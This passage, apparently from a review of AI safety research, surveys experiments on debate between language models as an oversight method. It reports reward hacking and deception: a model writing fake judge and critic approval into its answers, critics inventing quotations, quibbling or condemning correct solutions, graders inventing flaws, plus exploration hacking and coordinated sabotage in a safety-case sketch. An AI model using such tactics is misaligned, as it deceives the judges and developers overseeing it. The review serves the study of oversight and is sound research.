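Most of these experiments call the model assigned the wrong answer the dishonest debater, but a model may believe a wrong answer or disbelieve the right one it has to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, separated belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model held the same view after the rewording. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

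All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but the judge's opinions may also explain it. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its debates, whichever models were arguing, so its opinion seems to have decided many of them. If the judge usually shared the debaters' views, they would have won more often on the side they believed even if they argued both sides equally well.

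When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed, it preferred the insincere ones. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. The insincere arguments also contained more attacks on the opponent, while the sincere ones were more defensive. A judge that rewards debaters for the number or polish of their attacks could therefore favor the one that doesn't believe its own case. An external critique of the answer itself was impossible because the judge had nothing outside the debate to check on these questions. Carro and colleagues didn't record whether the attacks exposed contradictions or disputed facts. They also didn't give either side a special burden of proof.

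When debaters took turns, the judge also favored whoever spoke second in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker could answer the other's latest argument and had the last word. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing at the same time. But this bias may not show up in accuracy, because it helps the honest debater when that debater speaks second and hurts it when it speaks first. Reversing the order and comparing verdicts, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, would reveal the bias. Having debaters write at the same time avoids it with little downside.

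In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) had two expert models debate only when they disagreed, with each defending only an answer it believed. A weaker judge, which didn't see the original material, then decided by weighing the arguments for and against each answer in a structured way. Across six tasks, some in several languages and some with images, this did better than a single expert. Because the debaters are sincere, a contradiction is more likely to come from a mistake than from a lie. The judge has to rely on the experts' account of the material, which makes internal critique easier to use than external critique. But a comparison with a single expert can't show whether the benefit came from sincerity, the structure of the judge's reasoning or having a second model.

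In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the rules required each debater to keep every argument consistent with a general position. For example, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue throughout as if supersonic airliners had never flown. The researchers wanted to stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words. The rule makes the disagreement clearer, but it also requires the dishonest debater to tell a consistent story. Since the debaters had no source to quote, a judge who didn't already know the facts had little besides consistency to judge by.

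These coherent debates affected model judges differently. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with the false general belief, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. The study had no debates without the coherence rule, so it can't show whether the rule helped the honest side.

### How the judge's instructions affected the verdict

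None of these experiments varied the burden of proof while keeping everything else the same. The nearest thing to such a test is a check that Elasky and colleagues ran on their own instructions to the judge. In the code experiments, the original instructions included four relevant rules:

- Work through an example before deciding.
- Treat the proposer's defense of its own solution as biased.
- Reject a solution only if there is a specific input on which it fails.
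- Lean towards accepting the solution when in doubt.

The last two set a standard of proof for rejection and a default verdict, which together put the burden of proof on whoever thinks the program is wrong. A cautious supervisor would choose the opposite for a software update.

The rules didn't work as intended. The researchers looked at debates in which both debaters thought a program was right, and the judge agreed after the critic's opening but rejected the program after the full debate. The judge had often invented a failing input and made arithmetic errors while tracing it. Requiring a specific counterexample protects the proposer only if the counterexample has to be real.

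The researchers then removed all four rules and had the judge read the same transcripts again. For the 35-billion-parameter judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate, a change that could be due to chance. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the smaller figure is the safer estimate of how much debate helped on these problems. With the larger judge, removing the rules made little difference in either condition.

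Debate verdicts therefore changed less than consultancy verdicts when the instructions changed. This may be because a critic's specific objection or agreement leaves the judge with less doubt, and so less need to fall back on a default. However, some of the four rules have opposing effects. Distrusting the proposer encourages rejection, while leaning towards acceptance encourages acceptance, so removing the rules together could hide two large effects that cancel out. The result also doesn't show which side should have the burden of proof.

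A proper test would take little work, because the debates don't have to be run again. Researchers could give the same transcripts to the same judge under two instructions, one to accept a solution unless someone refutes it and the other to reject a solution unless someone proves it, and count how many right and wrong solutions the judge accepts under each. To compare the two kinds of attack, they could write two objections to the same wrong solution, one pointing out a contradiction in the proposer's explanation and the other giving an input on which the program fails. They would also need right solutions whose explanations contain contradictions, to see how often the judge rejects a right solution because of a mistake in its explanation.

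## Training models on debate

Such tests would show how a judge responds to current models' arguments, but training changes those arguments. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a model attempts a task many times, a judge scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one attempt in a hundred exploits a weakness in the judge, that attempt scores well and training makes others like it common, which researchers call reward hacking. A critic that helps the judge in an experiment without training, like Elasky and colleagues', may therefore stop helping once training rewards it for winning.

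### How training makes a judge less informative

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured this effect without a critic. It trained a small Qwen model on school-level math problems, with the same model acting as judge and no answer key. The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5. After training, it still accepted about 96% of right answers but also accepted 91% of wrong ones. The factor fell to about 1.07, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

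Changing the judge would not have solved the problem. In 255 cases, judges from three model families all accepted the model's answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

### Debaters that learned to quote more

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first experiment in which training models to debate made a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated difficult questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, each defending an assigned answer for two turns. During training, the model wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending.

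The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on verdicts from earlier debates. The original version was too agreeable and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, a small but statistically significant gain. Training consultants in a similar way also made them more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

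The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories as they had before training. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the trained judge.

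The debaters' attacks on each other contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from seeing evidence for both answers. Debates with only one turn, where neither side could respond, were just as accurate as debates with two turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can teach debaters to support their own answers, but weak evidence that it teaches them useful internal or external critique.

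### A critic that learned to reject everything

Arnesen and colleagues' debaters couldn't choose their answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves answers. A project that published early results in 2026 let the proposer write its own solutions to competition math problems. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The reward was zero-sum and depended on whether the judge accepted the solution.

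In the shorter version, the critic responded once to the solution. In the longer one, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. The researchers also trained one proposer without a critic and another with rewards based on the answer key.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, final accuracy for both debate versions was between those for training without a critic and training with the answer key. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, the four methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already identify nearly all the right solutions when training began.

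However, the judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, the weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Both judges could see this contradiction, but the critic still gained from it. The same tactics worked on the stronger judge too, but more slowly.

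The proposer could keep improving because the training method compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Training will therefore favor correct solutions until the critic becomes equally good at getting both kinds rejected. This means a developer could get a better proposer from a protocol whose verdicts are too unreliable to trust.

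The researchers blamed the reward, which gave the critic no reason to be honest, and the order of speaking, which gave it the last word. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They hadn't tested either change. They described the results as preliminary, because each run used a single random seed and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic.

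### A longer run with a limited critic

Google DeepMind's larger experiment had better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

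Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or an approving critic. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile over the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be finished or may come at any point among the remaining letters. After its solution, the model wrote imaginary comments in which the critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the solution.

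Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the higher peak because, on questions without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop training.

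Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of the training went into writing solutions. Slower learning could by itself have delayed the reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

The good result also depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a word limit, the objections kept getting longer until the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues then penalized objections that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but a short limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

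Even with the limit, the critic learned to raise trivial objections, such as complaining that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex, because the reward encouraged them. A critic that confirms a correct solution might receive none of the eight votes. If it quibbles instead, it receives 0.125 for winning over one vote and loses nothing if the quibble fails. After training, critics instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions behaved just like critics instructed to attack.

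Some objections were useful. One proposer claimed a minimum value that was possible only if a certain equation had three positive solutions, and the critic pointed out that the equation had only one at that value. This was an external critique that the judge could check by doing the math. Other objections were about steps the proposer had skipped, which is closer to saying that the proposer hasn't met its burden of proof. The judge's instructions supported some of these objections, because they told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it.

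When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as in the original debates with the stronger judge. But it did not make either side argue well, and the proposer also started writing in capital letters and accusing the critic.

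### Does the critic need training at all?

A developer might avoid these problems by training only the proposer and leaving the critic unchanged. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge, instead of training the models. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference.

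Kenton and colleagues' early tests suggest the opposite. When they trained the proposer against a fixed critic, it did no better than with no critic, and they concluded that the two have to learn together. One possible explanation for the difference is that training lets a proposer discover tricks that work against the same critic on every problem, while Arcadia Alignment's method considers each problem separately. Arcadia's experiment also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

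One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows why persuasive critiques need checking. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching path. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. A weak critique miscalculated the true value as 6, so it found no error. A more persuasive critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, which led the judge to put the probability that the program was correct at zero. The formula was wrong, but the critique's calculation was too, because the true value is 5. The first step reaches one end, the second returns to the middle, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average.

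### Making the critic prove its objections

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict can train it to give bad reasons. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found this problem while training a model to grade mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had human experts score proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The grader listed the flaws it found and gave its own score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing flaws that the proof didn't have.

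The researchers added a second model to check the grader's criticism. They trained this checker on experts' ratings of earlier criticisms, then multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's rating. The table shows the effect for a proof whose correct score is 0.5, assuming the checker makes no mistakes and the criticism has no other errors.

| The grader's report | Reward without the checker | Reward with the checker |
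|---|---|---|
| Names a real flaw and gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Names one real and one invented flaw and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented flaw and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no flaw and gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This puts a burden of proof on the critic. The checker's instructions are to assess only the flaws the grader alleges, and to accept a report of no flaws even if the proof has obvious errors. A missed flaw lowers the reward through the score, not through the checker's assessment. In this example, a grader that has found no flaws does better by saying so than by inventing one to justify the right score.

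With the checker in place, the average quality of the grader's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, the checker itself produced these quality ratings, and the grader was trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may reflect the checker's biases. The result is encouraging, but Shao and colleagues didn't report how many invented flaws remained, so it doesn't directly measure the reduction.

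They used a similar reward to encourage a model to admit mistakes in its own proofs. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the model's assessment of it for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof and called it perfect earned nothing, while one that accurately described the faults could earn 0.24. In a zero-sum debate, by contrast, a proposer that admits its answer is wrong loses.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human scores with automatic ones. Several graders examined each proof, and the checker reviewed any flaws they reported. If the checker confirmed none of these flaws, the proof received a 1, so proofs were accepted by default. Spot checks showed that the automatic scores agreed well with the experts' judgments.

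This was not a debate, because the grader was rewarded for accuracy and the first scores came from experts. A debate designer could still use the checker to reduce a critic's reward for invented objections, but the critic would then have a reason to fool the checker, as it learned to fool the judge. The hope is that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, as Shao and colleagues observed with proofs. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a critic to persuade honestly may still be slow. With access to the answer key during training, their model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

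### What a safety case has to assume about training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. It imagines an AI system that does research for an AI company inside a sealed data center and might sabotage that research. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
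2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

For the first claim, the developer needs evidence that training has converged on an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Early in training, later versions beat earlier ones. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign that their strategies were cycling. This suggests that training had converged, but an undiscovered strategy might still beat both. The critic had also settled into quibbling, so convergence alone didn't make it honest.

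The developer also has to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never raise an objection that would teach humans how to catch it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests continuing to train the critic while keeping the proposer fixed, to see whether the critic discovers attacks it should have found earlier. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking.

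None of these experiments tested a model that deliberately avoided right answers. In the closest runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer ended up about as accurate as usual. But this is a much easier test, because a model following a prompt will still try right answers now and then, and training can reward them.

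For the second claim, the sketch relies mainly on the equilibrium guarantee of prover-estimator debate. It notes that this protocol, unlike cross-examination, doesn't punish a debater for using a term inconsistently in different sub-claims. In the software debate, "all tests" might mean every required test in one sub-claim and every test the proposer ran in another. A judge who saw either sub-claim alone could think it was true, although the two together support a false conclusion. A developer may therefore need consistency attacks even in a protocol designed to test the truth of individual sub-claims.

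The third claim requires training to continue while the system is in use. Debates would assess all of its actions, and the company would regularly retrain it on the results. None of these experiments tested this arrangement. Kenton and colleagues' finding that accuracy lasted through many training steps is somewhat reassuring, but in their runs without a critic, further training made the models worse. Continued training protects the company only if the judge's rewards remain sound.

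Exploits may also spread easily to new tasks. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while each math problem needs its own solution. If so, a few training questions with an exploitable judge could affect how the system behaves on many others.

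The fourth claim depends on whether errors cluster. Suppose each research run involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and successful sabotage needs at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a system could make ten errors in one run and none in the next nine, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. The sketch proposes resetting the data center after each run to make it harder for the system to coordinate its errors in this way, but it acknowledges that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

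Math problems and programs are useful for these experiments because researchers can measure when a judge goes wrong. They are less informative about research plans or policy advice, where a persuasive false argument may be harder to recognize. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) found no overall gain from a competitive training reward over a non-competitive one. Lechner and colleagues showed that, in their model of learning, having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

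The math experiments also scored only the final answer, so a proposer could get a full score with bad reasoning. None of them was designed to produce obfuscated arguments, and competition problems have fairly short solutions, so the experiments offer little evidence about how well a trained critic would handle such arguments.
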